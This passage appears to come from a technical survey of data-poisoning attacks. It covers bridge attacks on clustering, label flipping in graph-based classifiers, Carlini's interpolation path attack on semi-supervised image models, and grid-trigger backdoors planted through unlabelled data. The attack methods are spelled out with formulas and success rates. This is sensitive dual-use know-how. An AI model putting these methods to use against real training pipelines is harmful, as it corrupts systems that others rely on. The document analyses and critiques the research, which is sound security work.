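An attacker can't always create an example at the exact midpoint. Biggio, Rieck and colleagues (2014) faced this problem in *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering*, when they attacked Malheur, an open-source tool that groups malware by behaviour. Malheur notes which kinds of event occur in records of programs running in an isolated environment. The attack samples had to remain working malware, so the attacker could add actions to a program but not remove any. The attack builds a bridge between two programs by copying one and adding actions from the other until the copy is about equally far from both.

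On the data that Malheur's developers had used, adding 2% of such samples reduced the number of clusters from 40 to 5, and adding 5% left only one. The clusters probably merged instead of breaking apart because the cut-off was fixed in advance on separate data. An algorithm with a fixed cut-off treats a bridge as a real connection. One that can lower its cut-off may break the bridge, but split genuine clusters in the process.

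The attack was weaker on 657 newer samples from five malware families. Some of the bridge samples were further from both clusters than the clusters were from each other, so they formed separate clusters instead of joining the original two. The measure of damage still reached 250. The paper describes this as 250 changed pairs, but its formula takes the square root of twice the number of changed pairs, so a value of 250 means that about 31,000 of the 54,000 possible pairs changed.

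### Which clustering rules resist bridges

Single linkage clusters are easy to join with added points because the method measures the distance between two clusters only by their closest members. Biggio and colleagues suggested in 2013 that methods based on averages or densities might be more robust. Later experiments support this for average-based methods but much less for density-based ones.

#### Requiring density

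DBSCAN, a widely used density-based algorithm, calls a point a core point if at least a set number of points lie within a distance ε of it. It puts core points in the same cluster if they are within ε of each other. Other points within ε of a core point join its cluster, and the rest count as noise. To join two clusters, a bridge therefore needs enough points to form an unbroken chain of core points, each within ε of the next.

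DBSCAN's core-point requirement only moderately increases the number of points an attacker must add. A bridge across a gap of 10ε needs 9 points against single linkage with a cut-off of ε. Against DBSCAN, an evenly spaced bridge needs 19 if a core point must have five points within ε, counting itself. Crussell and Kegelmeyer showed in 2015 that bridges work against DBSCAN.

The density requirement also excludes genuine data. In the road example, suppose ε is 1 and a core point needs three points within that distance. Before the attack, the houses at 8.5 and 10 count as noise, so village B no longer forms a cluster. Adding the attacker's points at 7 and 8 still puts the house at 8.5 in A's cluster.

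HDBSCAN\* adapts the distance to different parts of the data, so it can find dense and sparse clusters in the same dataset. In *Sonic*, Villani, Lazzaro and colleagues (2024) attacked it by altering existing examples instead of adding new ones. Their program starts with random changes that push examples towards a neighbouring cluster, keeps the most damaging versions, then combines them and changes them again. It favours attacks that alter few features.

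Rerunning HDBSCAN\* for every version would be slow, so Sonic uses a similar algorithm that updates only the altered examples. With 1% of the examples altered, this made the attack about 27 times faster on MNIST and 84 times faster on CIFAR-10. The attack damaged HDBSCAN\* about as much as it did when the search used HDBSCAN\* itself. On MNIST, altering more images did more damage than altering each image more strongly.

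#### Comparing whole clusters

Other rules use more than the distance between the closest members. Complete linkage defines the distance between two clusters as the distance between their farthest members, and average linkage uses the mean over all pairs. Ward's method merges the two clusters whose union least increases the spread within clusters. Adding a point midway between two clusters doesn't bring their farthest members closer, and it has little effect on an average over thousands of pairs.

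Villani and colleagues tested these rules on examples that Sonic had altered to mislead HDBSCAN\*. The table shows how closely the clusterings before and after the attack agree, where 1 means they are identical and 0 means they agree no more than by chance. The weaker attacks changed each feature by at most 0.2, while the stronger ones altered 10% of examples and changed each feature by at most 0.5. Dataset 1 is probably MNIST and dataset 2 is probably a collection of newsgroup posts, although the paper's captions label both sets of results as coming from the newsgroup posts.

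| Clustering rule | Dataset 1, 1% altered | Dataset 1, 10% altered | Dataset 2, 5% altered | Dataset 2, 10% altered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single linkage | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| DBSCAN\* (a variant of DBSCAN) | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| HDBSCAN\* | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Average linkage | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Complete linkage | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Ward's method | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

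The weaker attack had already done all the damage it could to single linkage and DBSCAN\*. The last three rules held up much better, but partly because the attack wasn't aimed at them. When Villani and colleagues aimed the strong attack on dataset 2 at Ward's method itself, agreement fell to 0.58 instead of 0.93. *Poisoning Complete-Linkage Hierarchical Clustering* (Biggio, Bulò and colleagues, 2014) describes an attack designed for complete linkage, which was effective on artificial data, malware and digits.

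Added points can also shift the clusters in methods based on averages, even without forming a bridge. Suppose k-means starts with the two villages as its clusters, with centres at 3 and 9.25. The added points at 7 and 8 are closer to B's centre, so they join B's cluster and pull its centre towards the gap. When the algorithm settles, one house, at 6, has moved to B's cluster, but the villages haven't merged.

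This resistance comes with a preference for compact clusters. In the half-moon example, a whole arc counts as a cluster 2 wide under complete linkage, so the method tends to join nearby pieces of different arcs first. Single linkage and DBSCAN can follow each arc from end to end because they accept chains of short steps, but a bridge is also such a chain. A developer who switches to a rule that favours compact clusters therefore gives up some of the cases in which unlabelled data are most useful.

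### Changing labels in a graph

Some attacks on graph methods change the labels instead of the inputs. The attacker needs access to the labelled set, which is small enough for a developer to check by hand, but each changed label can affect many predictions.

In label propagation, the value of each unlabelled example is a weighted average of the known labels. An attacker who knows the graph can calculate these weights and find the labels that matter most. Liu and colleagues give the example of a group of unlabelled points that are close to one labelled example and far from all the others, so that flipping that one label changes the predicted labels of the whole group.

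They tested the attack on MNIST images of 1 and 7. According to their abstract, flipping two of 50 labels raised the error to about 50%, while the main text reports a fall in accuracy from 98.46% to 50% after three flips. Random guessing would give an error of about 50%, but so would putting every image in one class, and label propagation is prone to such imbalances. A few flips may have pushed most of the values past ½ at once.

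More labels made the model more resistant. With 1,000 labels, the attacker needed five flips on the digits and about 30 on a collection of texts to raise the error to about 50%. Keeping the true labels of the unlabelled examples secret didn't help, because the attacker could use the model's own predictions instead. On the two classification tasks, the attacker chose the same flips with these predictions as with the true labels in almost every case.

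Franci, Cordy and colleagues (2022), in *Influence-Driven Data Poisoning in Graph-Based Semi-Supervised Classifiers*, use a simpler way to choose which labels to flip. For each labelled example, they count the unlabelled examples that get more than half of their direct influence from it, then flip the labels with the highest counts. They compared this with Liu and colleagues' two search methods. The table shows the error of label propagation on the digits 1 and 7 with about 650 labels, which was 1.25% without an attack.

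| Labels flipped | Liu and colleagues, one flip at a time | Liu and colleagues, probabilistic search | Franci and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 3.04% | 5.41% | 16.22% |
| 10% | 3.04% | 9.69% | 27.05% |
| 20% | 3.04% | 19.46% | 43.98% |

Even the strongest attack needed about 130 flips to get close to the 50% error that Liu and colleagues reported with two or three flips. The larger number of labels probably explains only part of the difference, since two or three flips out of 50 labels is equivalent to about 33 out of 650. The two teams may also have built their graphs with different length scales. The one-at-a-time search stopped making progress after the first 5% of labels, so the comparison may understate what a well-tuned version of that search could do.

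A separate classifier trained on the propagated labels can correct limited damage, but not widespread errors. When 5% of about 3,250 labels were flipped, label propagation had an error of 17.47%. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, had an error of 1.62% on new images after training on both the known and propagated labels. When 20% of the labels were flipped, the forest's error rose to 33.71%.

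Franci and colleagues also used their influence count for defence. After an attacker flipped 10% of the 650 labels, they rechecked the most influential labels, a third as many as the attacker had flipped. The error fell from 27.05% to 15.80%, while labelling the same number of new images reduced it only to 24.06%. But the attacker and the defender ranked the labels the same way, so every label the defender rechecked had been flipped. Against an attacker with a different ranking, the same amount of checking would probably find fewer wrong labels.

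## Making a classifier mislabel one chosen input

A bridge between two clusters can change many labels at once, but Carlini's attack, *interpolation consistency poisoning*, uses one to change the label of a single image. The attacker adds a path of unlabelled images that starts at a correctly labelled image from another class and ends at the target. During training, the network extends the label along the path until it reaches the target. Against FixMatch on CIFAR-10, adding 50 images (0.1% of the unlabelled set) made the network mislabel the target in seven of eight attempts.

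### Building the path

Suppose the attacker wants the finished model to classify a certain photograph of a ship as a frog. The ship photograph is the target, x\*. The attacker picks a frog photograph from the labelled training set as the source, x′, and blends the two pixel by pixel:

x_α = (1 − α) · x′ + α · x\*

The result is the frog photograph at α = 0 and the ship photograph at α = 1. A pixel with a brightness of 200 in the frog photograph and 40 in the ship photograph has a brightness of 160 at α = 0.25 and 80 at α = 0.75. The attacker makes a series of these blends, including the two original photographs, and posts them where the developer will collect them as unlabelled data.

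The attack takes almost no computing power, because the attacker doesn't have to train a network. But the attacker must have the exact target image in advance, since it is part of the path. Carlini tested the poisoned models on that same image, so the experiments don't show whether they would also misclassify a new photograph of the same ship. Consistency regularisation would probably extend the wrong label to shifted or mirrored copies of the target image.

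In the road example, a single well-placed point changed a label. Carlini's two-dimensional illustration shows why one point may not be enough against a neural network. The network labels a lone point near the decision boundary correctly, and the boundary barely moves. But a path of closely spaced points can spread the wrong label to the chosen input.

### Why the label spreads

According to Carlini, the attack redirects the way guessed labels normally spread from labelled images to their neighbours. Once the network has learned the labelled frog, it soon becomes confident that the first few blends, which are almost identical to that image, also show a frog. This happens because networks usually respond smoothly to small changes and also train on altered copies of each image.

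When a blend passes FixMatch's confidence threshold, the network trains on it with the label "frog". This makes the network more confident that the next blend is a frog, and the process repeats until the network labels the ship a frog too. MixMatch has no threshold, but Carlini argues that its sharpening of probabilities has a similar effect.

The network's first guesses on the path are correct, since a blend of 95% frog and 5% ship looks like a frog. Each later guess only has to match the one before it, so the network never has to make a sudden large mistake.

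If this explanation is right, the network's confidence in the attacker's class should rise during training, and the blends should change class in order from source to target. Carlini checked this by saving the network's predictions after every epoch, a fixed stretch of training, and plotted one FixMatch run:

| Point in training | Prediction |
| --- | --- |
| Start | Every image on the path has a 10% probability of the attacker's class, as expected by chance with ten classes |
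| Epoch 10 | The network begins to classify the source correctly |
| After that | The attacker's class spreads to the blends, starting with those closest to the source |
| Epoch 80 | The network begins to put the target in the attacker's class |
| End | Every image on the path is in the attacker's class |

Carlini predicted this order, but it is fairly weak evidence that labels spread from one blend to the next. A blend at α = 0.25 is three-quarters source, so a network would probably recognise the source's class in it sooner than in a blend at 0.75, even if no label spread between them.

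The network might also learn from all the blends at once. The lecture notes *CY 7790, Lecture 10* (Abascal and Chaudhari, 2021) describe Poison Frogs, an attack on supervised learning that overlays a copy of the target at 30% opacity on 50 poisoned images. A blend at α = 0.3 contains the same proportion of the target. Training the network to classify such blends as frogs could teach it to associate the ship's features directly with "frog". Carlini's experiments with the spacing of the blends and with other kinds of path help distinguish the two explanations.

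### Where to place the images

The attacker has to decide how to distribute a limited number of images along the path. Carlini describes the distribution with a density function, ρ(α), and uses

ρ(α) = 1.5 − α

The total area under this line between 0 and 1 is 1, so the area under any part of it is the share of images placed there. The area for the half nearer the source is 1.5 × 0.5 − 0.5²/2 = 0.625, so about 31 of 50 images fall in that half and 19 in the half nearer the target. The density falls from 1.5 at the source to 0.5 at the target, so neighbouring images are about 1.3% of the path apart near the source and 4% apart near the target.

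Carlini chose this function after testing eleven against FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels. The table shows six of them and how many of 50 images each would place, on average, in the first and last tenth of the path (not counting the two fixed ends).

| Density function | First tenth | Last tenth | Successes at 0.1% | At 0.2% | At 0.5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1 − α)² | 13.6 | 0.05 | 0 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
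| φ(α + 0.5) | 7.1 | 2.9 | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| α | 0.5 | 9.5 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| 1 (even spacing) | 5 | 5 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| 1 − α | 9.5 | 0.5 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| 1.5 − α | 7.3 | 2.8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The way the attacks failed supports the idea that the label spreads step by step. With (1 − α)², which leaves the end of the path almost empty, the label usually reached α = 0.9 but not the target. With α, which leaves the beginning almost empty, the label usually stopped near the source, but it reached the target whenever it got past α = 0.25. In both cases the label stopped where the images were sparse, which would be harder to explain if the network learned from all the blends at once.

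I wouldn't rely much on the exact ranking. Carlini doesn't define φ, but it usually means the standard bell curve, and the image counts in the table assume that it does here. If so, φ(α + 0.5) distributes the images almost exactly as 1.5 − α does, yet at the lowest poisoning rate it succeeded once and 1.5 − α succeeded seven times. Either φ means something else or chance had a large effect. The best of eleven results, each based on eight attempts, is also probably partly luck. With 250 images (0.5%), every function succeeded at least six times, so the spacing matters much less when there are more images along the path.

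Carlini also tried to calculate the best spacing instead of guessing it. One method trained classifiers repeatedly to find where the next image would help most. Another started with 500 images and removed them for as long as the attack still worked. A third measured how far training on one image raises the network's confidence about nearby images. All three failed because the effect of each image depends on which others are present. The searches often produced paths that needed more images than evenly spaced paths did.

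### How often the attack works

For each setting, Carlini made eight attempts with randomly chosen source and target images. The models trained with 40 labeled images each on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and 1,000 on STL-10. A poisoning rate of 0.1% is 50 images for CIFAR-10, about 600 for SVHN and 100 for STL-10.

| Dataset | Method | Successes at 0.1% | At 0.2% | At 0.5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
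| CIFAR-10 | MixMatch | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | UDA | 5 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | FixMatch | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| SVHN | MixMatch | 4 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| SVHN | UDA | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| SVHN | FixMatch | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| STL-10 | MixMatch | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| STL-10 | FixMatch | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The average success rate was 67% at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, 81% at 0.2% and 91% at 0.5%. Ordinary mistakes can't explain these rates. If a model misclassifies 11% of images and spreads its errors evenly over nine wrong classes, the chance that it puts a given image in a given wrong class is about 1.2%.

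The individual results are much less precise than the averages. Seven successes in eight attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 47% to nearly 100%. For MixMatch on SVHN with 40 labels and a poisoning rate of 0.1%, Carlini reports four successes in one table and six in another. The experiments in each table reuse the same image pairs, which makes comparisons between methods fairer but means that the 64 attempts at each poisoning rate cover fewer than 64 different pairs. More attempts would have taken a lot of computing time, because a single FixMatch run on one graphics processor takes 20 hours for CIFAR-10 and more than five days for STL-10.

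Extra labels protect some methods. When Carlini increased the number of CIFAR-10 labels from 40 to 4,000, successes at 0.1% fell from five to one for MixMatch and from five to two for UDA, but stayed at seven for FixMatch. On SVHN, extra labels made little difference to any of the three. Carlini suggests that extra labels help because the model has to guess less.

### Easy and hard images

To find out whether some images are easier to attack than others, Carlini trained 1,600 FixMatch models, one for each pairing of 40 source images with 40 target images. Both sets contained four images from every CIFAR-10 class. To save time, Carlini used half the unlabelled data and a quarter of the usual training for each model. The attack succeeded on 51% of the models.

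Carlini attributes the lower rate to the shorter training. But the path also had fewer images, because 0.1% of the smaller dataset is 25 images. If the 1,600 combinations include all possible pairs, 160 of them connect two images of the same class, so those attempts can count as successes without the model making a mistake. Without those pairs, the success rate would be about 46%.

Success depended much more on the class the attacker wanted than on the target's own class. Attempts to get an image classified as a bird or a cat succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 25% for a horse. Each class had only four source images, though, and some sources could poison almost any target while others rarely worked. The low rate for horses may therefore be due more to four poor source images than to the class itself.

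Targets also differed, and Carlini tried several times to explain why but couldn't. The only way to identify a good source was to train models and see. Abascal and Chaudhari record a suggestion from a class discussion that distance from the rest of the data might explain the difference.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, studied the question for supervised learning using gradient matching, an attack that makes barely visible changes to correctly labelled training images. They hypothesized that a target is harder to poison if a network trained on clean data classifies it correctly and consistently. To measure this, they trained 100 clean networks and counted how often the networks classified each test image correctly over 40 epochs.

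They then attacked the 50 most and 50 least consistently classified images of each CIFAR-10 class, 72,000 times in all. For aeroplanes, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on the most consistent images and 94% on the least consistent. The network's confidence at the end of training was a poor predictor of success, which seems to depend instead on how the network classifies the image throughout training.

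Comparing the extremes makes the relationship look stronger than it is for typical images. Among 200 randomly chosen images from one class, the correlation between consistency and attack success was only −0.14 for gradient matching, though −0.51 for another attack. On a dataset with 200 classes, consistency didn't reliably predict success. The least consistent group can also include images that the clean network already puts in the attacker's class. Xu and colleagues found 1,135 such cases among 9,000 combinations of image and class, and describe removing them only for a later part of their analysis.

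A similar effect could occur in Carlini's attack. The target is in the unlabelled data, so genuine photographs of ships also influence its guessed label. If the network confidently labels the target "ship" before "frog" spreads along the path to it, the network trains on the correct label, which makes that label harder to change. Targets that a network classifies correctly early in training would then be difficult to poison. This is my extrapolation from supervised learning, and it doesn't explain why some sources work better than others.

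Xu and colleagues' results also weaken Carlini's contrast between the 0.1% needed for unlabelled data and the 1% that similar attacks on supervised learning required. At a rate of 0.1%, gradient matching still succeeded on 26% of the most consistently classified dogs and 66% of the least consistent, so supervised models are not safe at that rate, although Xu and colleagues' attacker is stronger and knows all the training data and the network's design.

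### Attacking without a known label

The standard attack needs at least one image from the labelled set. Carlini first tried to avoid this requirement by starting the path from an arbitrary unlabelled frog photograph. The source and the target always ended up in the same class, but that class was rarely "frog" and most often neither "frog" nor "ship".

By chance, the network had become confident in a label, such as "dog", for a blend somewhere in the middle of the path, and that label spread in both directions. This is some of the best evidence for Carlini's explanation, because the final label came from neither end of the path.

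Carlini added paths connecting the source to several other images. These paths make the network more likely to label the source correctly and so to spread that label to the target, but they also use up more of the attacker's images. Across MixMatch, UDA and FixMatch on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, 17 of 48 attempts succeeded at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and 24 of 48 at 1%.

Every attempt made the model misclassify the target, though sometimes not as the class the attacker wanted. The lack of a known label is therefore a serious obstacle only for an attacker who wants one particular class.

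### Blends that look like photographs

A pixel blend of a frog and a ship looks like a double exposure, and a person screening the data might reject it. Carlini therefore also built paths with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a neural network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic image. Gradually changing one image's numbers into another's gradually changes what the image shows. For example, a face can turn from left to right instead of fading from one view into the other.

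The attacker finds the numbers that reproduce the source and the target as closely as possible, then generates a series of images between them. Because the reproductions aren't exact, the attacker adds a short pixel blend at each end to connect the series to the real photographs.

This attack succeeded in nine of ten attempts on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 1%. Carlini calls the success rate slightly lower than usual and suggests that the path is less direct. One failure in ten attempts is no evidence of a real difference. The poisoning rate is a more important limitation, because it was ten times the 0.1% used in the first experiment and Carlini reports no results for GAN paths at lower rates.

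The result also makes it less likely that the attack works mainly by overlaying the target on other images, because most of this path consists of newly generated pictures that contain no faint copy of the target. Only the short blend at the target's end contains part of the original photograph.

### Starting from a trained network

Developers often start with a network that somebody has already trained and continue training it on new data. An attacker who has a copy of the starting network can make the path much shorter. The attacker searches for the smallest change δ that makes the network put the target in the desired class:

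minimise ‖δ‖ such that f(x\* + δ) = y\*

The attacker uses the altered target, x\* + δ, as the source. It is an adversarial example, so it may still look like a ship although the network already classifies it as a frog. The attacker doesn't need a labelled frog, and the wrong label only has to spread a short distance to reach x\*.

Carlini trained a starting network with semi-supervised learning on half of the unlabelled data, then gave the network to the attacker, who poisoned the other half at a rate of 0.1%. When training resumed, eight of ten attempts succeeded. Carlini describes this as even more effective than the standard attack, but the success rate is slightly below the seven in eight of the first experiment. The attack does appear to work faster, since the target changed class very soon after training resumed.

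The standard attack starts from a correctly labeled input and leads the network to mislabel the target. This version starts from an input the network already mislabels. It works because the network isn't smooth around the target, and training spreads the error over the short distance from that input to the target.

### Changes that didn't help

Even with the best spacing Carlini found, the attacker's label sometimes spreads only partway along the path. It may reach α = 0.9, but after a certain point in training the predicted labels stop changing, and the classifier still labels the target correctly. Carlini doesn't know why. One possibility is that the images near the target have already acquired its correct label, so neither label can spread further.

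Carlini also connected several sources to the same target, but a single path always worked better for a given number of images. Dividing 50 images among five paths leaves ten in each, with gaps about five times as wide. If the label can't spread across those gaps, five paths can easily be worse than one.

Carlini also tried adding random noise to the blends. Image files store brightness in whole steps, so two blends with nearly the same α can be identical, and noise would make them different. A little noise didn't help, and more noise made the attack less effective. Adding the same image twice still worked better than adding it once, because the network trained on it twice as often.

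Noise may do harm by moving neighbouring images apart. Suppose the source and target typically differ by 60 brightness steps in each of their 3,072 pixel values. Two blends 2% of the path apart are then separated by a distance of about 67. Independent noise with a standard deviation of one step raises this to about 103. But networks tolerate random noise quite well, so the extra distance may not fully explain the harm.

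Carlini also tested an attacker who could add one correctly labelled image as well as the unlabelled ones. Several ways of designing that image, including the Poison Frogs method, worked no better than choosing a good source image from the existing labelled data.

Carlini gives two reasons why nearby images receive the same label: networks usually respond smoothly to small changes, and they train on altered copies of images. Carlini didn't vary the two separately, so these experiments don't show how much each contributes.

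### Replications and newer methods

There seems to be no published replication of the attack in its original form. A small programming project, *Poisoning unlabeled Dataset for Semi Supervised Learning*, applied the idea to MNIST digits, trying to make a ladder network, an older semi-supervised model, classify 4s in general as 9s. At a poisoning rate of 3%, pixel blends raised the share of 4s classified as 9s from 2.7% to 47.6%, but at 1% the share was only 3.1%. Paths through a generative model's space were much less effective, reaching 9.3% at a rate of 3%.

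The more successful attack also reduced the model's overall accuracy from 95.5% to 89.0%, which a developer might notice. The project's weak result at 1% doesn't contradict Carlini's findings, because the project attacked a whole class instead of one image. The project confirms only that unlabelled blends can mislead another kind of semi-supervised learner.

*Poisoning Semi-supervised Federated Learning via Unlabeled Data* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) adapts the attack to federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without handing over their data. Liu, Yuan and colleagues report that poisoning 0.1% of the unlabelled data can be enough to make the model misclassify a chosen image. But they replaced the path of blends with noisy versions of an image, so their experiments don't test whether a label spreads along a path.

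Later research has mostly pursued other goals. In *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2022) planted backdoors in models trained with newer methods, including FlexMatch. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025) also focuses on backdoors, while Knauer and colleagues try to lower a model's overall accuracy.

As of late 2026, no one seems to have published a test of Carlini's path attack on FlexMatch or later methods. FlexMatch's low thresholds early in training could help the attack, because the network would accept the label of each blend sooner. They could also hinder it, because the network could start training on a mistaken guess about a blend in the middle of the path, or a correct one about the target, before the attacker's label spreads that far.

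The effect of general-purpose pretraining is just as uncertain. Carlini's starting network had already learned the same task, and the attacker had its weights, whereas many developers now start with a network that has learned features from other images. Such a network may recognise the target correctly from the start, which would make the attack harder. But it may also recognise the source sooner and treat neighbouring blends as more alike, which would help the wrong label spread.

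## Planting triggers and lowering accuracy through guessed labels

Carlini's attack targets a single image, whereas a backdoor works on any image that contains the trigger, including photographs taken after the attack. In supervised learning, an attacker can plant a backdoor by adding the trigger to some training images and labelling them all with the target class, the class the attacker wants the model to assign to triggered images. With unlabelled data, the attacker can't set the labels and needs the model to guess the target class. The attacker can either cause a wrong guess or choose images that really belong to the target class.

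### Disguised images

*DeHiB* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that relies on the victim's model guessing wrong labels for unlabelled images. Suppose the target class is "horse". The attacker trains a network on the labelled data and uses it to find an adversarial change that makes the network classify a photograph of a truck as a horse. The attacker makes such changes to images from several classes, such as trucks, birds and ships, adds the same trigger to all of them and puts them in the unlabelled set. If the victim's model also guesses "horse" for these images, it can learn to associate the trigger with that label.

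An altered photograph of a truck satisfies the smoothness assumption in pixel space, because it is close to the original and still shows a truck. But it lies among photographs of horses in the network's learned features. The cluster assumption fails there because one cluster contains several classes.

The disguise works only if the victim's network makes the same mistake as the attacker's. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 100 poisoned images, or 0.2% of the training data. FixMatch put 35.8% of triggered test images in the target class when the attacker had the victim's labelled images, and 0.9% when the attacker did not. For four other methods, the rate fell from 10.9–22.0% to about 1%.

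When the attacker didn't have the victim's labelled images, Shejwalkar and colleagues substituted the same number of randomly chosen labelled images from CIFAR-10. FixMatch used only 100 labels, and two networks that learn from different sets of 100 labelled images probably make different mistakes.

Shejwalkar and colleagues blame the strong augmentations in modern training methods, which can undo a delicate adversarial change. But FixMatch used those augmentations in both tests, so they can't be the only reason for the fall from 35.8% to 0.9%.

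In *Unlabeled Backdoor Poisoning in Semi-Supervised Learning*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2022) also planted a backdoor through unlabelled images. According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, this attack requires access to the labelled data too.

*Trojaning semi-supervised learning model via poisoning wild images on the web* (Feng and Li, 2023), a follow-up by the same team, describes an attack that needs no such access. It also points out that DeHiB assumes the victim trains on the labelled data first and adds the unlabelled data later. In that case, an attacker who has the labelled data can closely imitate the model that guesses the first labels. FixMatch and most other current methods, however, train on both from the start.

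Feng and Li compared two sources of poisoned images. They added faint patterns to 500 CIFAR-10 images, 1% of the training set, and trained FixMatch with 4,000 labels. When all 500 images came from the target class, "ship", the model classified 97.12% of triggered test images as ships. When the images came from different classes, it classified only 8.79% as ships. A model with no backdoor puts about 10% of CIFAR-10 test images in each class, so the attack probably had no effect in the second case.

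Feng and Li attribute the failure to the model's tendency to correct its guesses. As training continues, the model recognises more of the poisoned trucks as trucks and the poisoned birds as birds. The trigger then appears with many different labels, so it is useless for predicting any of them.

### Correct guesses that plant a backdoor

Shejwalkar and colleagues' own attack therefore uses only images of the target class. The trigger is a faint grid of brighter lines across the whole image. On CIFAR-10, the grid for FixMatch brightens pixels by 20 of the 255 brightness steps. If the target class is "horse", the attack works as follows:

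1. FixMatch learns what horses look like from the labelled images, none of which has a grid.
2. It recognises the horses in the poisoned images and correctly guesses "horse".
3. It trains on altered copies of these images with that label.
4. The horses differ in colour, pose and background, but the grid is always the same. The network finds the grid easier to learn and starts to rely on it.
5. After training, the network classifies a truck with a grid as a horse.

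All the poisoned images are horses and their guessed labels are correct, so the training data satisfy both the smoothness and the cluster assumptions. The assumptions fail only when the attacker adds the grid to images of other classes. A truck with a faint grid is very close to the same truck without one, but the network gives the two different labels. If the network has learned to treat images with a grid as one cluster, that cluster now contains trucks as well as horses.

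To check this explanation, Shejwalkar and colleagues tracked the guessed labels during training. The target class, "horse", is number 7 in CIFAR-10. For FixMatch, the average class number guessed for poisoned images moved towards 7 as the attack became more successful. This measure is crude, because equal numbers of "frog" (6) and "ship" (8) guesses would also average 7. For ReMixMatch, a successor to MixMatch, they plotted the model's confidence in the target class, which became very high before the model learned the trigger.

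#### Three lessons about triggers

After testing older attacks, Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded that

- the poisoned images should come from the target class
- the trigger should cover the whole image
- the trigger should be a repeating pattern that survives noise.

Feng and Li's comparison strongly supports the advice about the target class. The other two lessons are easier to assess by comparing supervised learning, where the poisoned images already have the target label, with FixMatch, which has to guess it. The table shows the share of triggered CIFAR-10 test images that the model classified as the target class. "Small squares" are four bright squares, and Narcissus is an adversarial pattern that spans the image. All the poisoned images came from the target class.

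| Trigger | Supervised | Supervised with strong alterations | FixMatch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small squares | 83.4% | 0.0% | 10.1% |
| Narcissus | 100.0% | 99.5% | 0.0% |
| Grid | 99.8% | 88.9% | 88.1% |

When Shejwalkar and colleagues added strong alterations in supervised learning, the square triggers failed, even though the researchers had poisoned 5% of the data instead of the usual 0.2%. Strong alterations often crop or cover part of an image, which can remove a small trigger. A grid stays partly visible wherever the image is cropped.

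Narcissus failed for a different reason. Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest two explanations: cropping damages the pattern, and the model no longer guesses the target class. The results in the table support the second explanation, because strong alterations barely affected Narcissus when the training images were already labelled. In their illustration, FixMatch guessed "deer", "cat" and "bird" for three cropped horses with the Narcissus pattern.

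The evidence that a trigger has to repeat is weaker. Shejwalkar and colleagues tried three other patterns that covered the image. The patterns failed, which they attributed to a lack of repetition, but they also described two of the three as somewhat repetitive.

Feng and Li's results show that the advice about size and repetition isn't a strict rule. Their successful patterns differ from image to image, and one older attack with an 8-by-8-pixel square reached 75.47% against FixMatch on SVHN. Feng and Li used more poisoned images and more labels than Shejwalkar and colleagues, so a less robust trigger may have been enough.

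#### Where the attack works

The next table shows the grid's success rate on triggered test images from outside the target class. Poisoned images made up 0.2% of the training data (0.1% for UDA on CIFAR-10).

| Method | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MixMatch | 96.8% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 92.8% |
| ReMixMatch | 84.3% | 51.1% | 82.2% | 97.1% |
| UDA | 81.5% | 95.5% | 57.1% | not tested |
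| FixMatch | 88.1% | 97.1% | 92.4% | 91.8% |
| FlexMatch | 87.9% | 50.1% | 49.8% | not tested |

The attack's success rate exceeded 80% in 14 of the 18 settings and was between 49.8% and 57.1% in the other four. *Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-supervised Learning* (2024) quotes 97% for this attack, which is the top of the range. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell by at most 1.5 percentage points, and for FixMatch on CIFAR-10 it rose from 91.1% to 93.5%.

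The attacker knew the training algorithm but not the labelled images or the type of network. The brightness of the grid varied from 10 to 40 steps between datasets and algorithms, so a real attacker might have to guess a suitable value.

The attack depends on how well the model recognises the target class. On CIFAR-10, FixMatch classified only 72% of birds and 65% of cats correctly, and the backdoor was less successful for these classes because the model gave fewer poisoned images the desired label. In Carlini's path attack, by contrast, bird and cat were among the easiest classes to make the model assign to another image.

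Classes that the model recognises very well can also be hard to backdoor. FixMatch classified frogs and ships well, but the backdoor succeeded only about 65% of the time. Shejwalkar and colleagues suspect that these classes are so easy to learn that the network learns them without relying on the grid. Neither explanation covers every case. On SVHN, FixMatch and FlexMatch recognised the target class equally well without an attack (96.3%), yet the attack succeeded 97.1% of the time against one and 50.1% against the other.

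Adding more poisoned images doesn't always strengthen the attack. Shejwalkar and colleagues tried poisoning rates from 0.1% to 0.5% and found the attack relatively weak at both ends. At the low end, the model labeled almost all the poisoned images as the target class, but there were too few for it to learn the trigger. At the high end, it gave some of them other labels, which weakened the link between the grid and the target class. These tests trained FixMatch for only a quarter of the usual time, so a longer run might have corrected more of the guesses. Feng and Li's attack succeeded at a poisoning rate of 1%, with 40 times as many labels.

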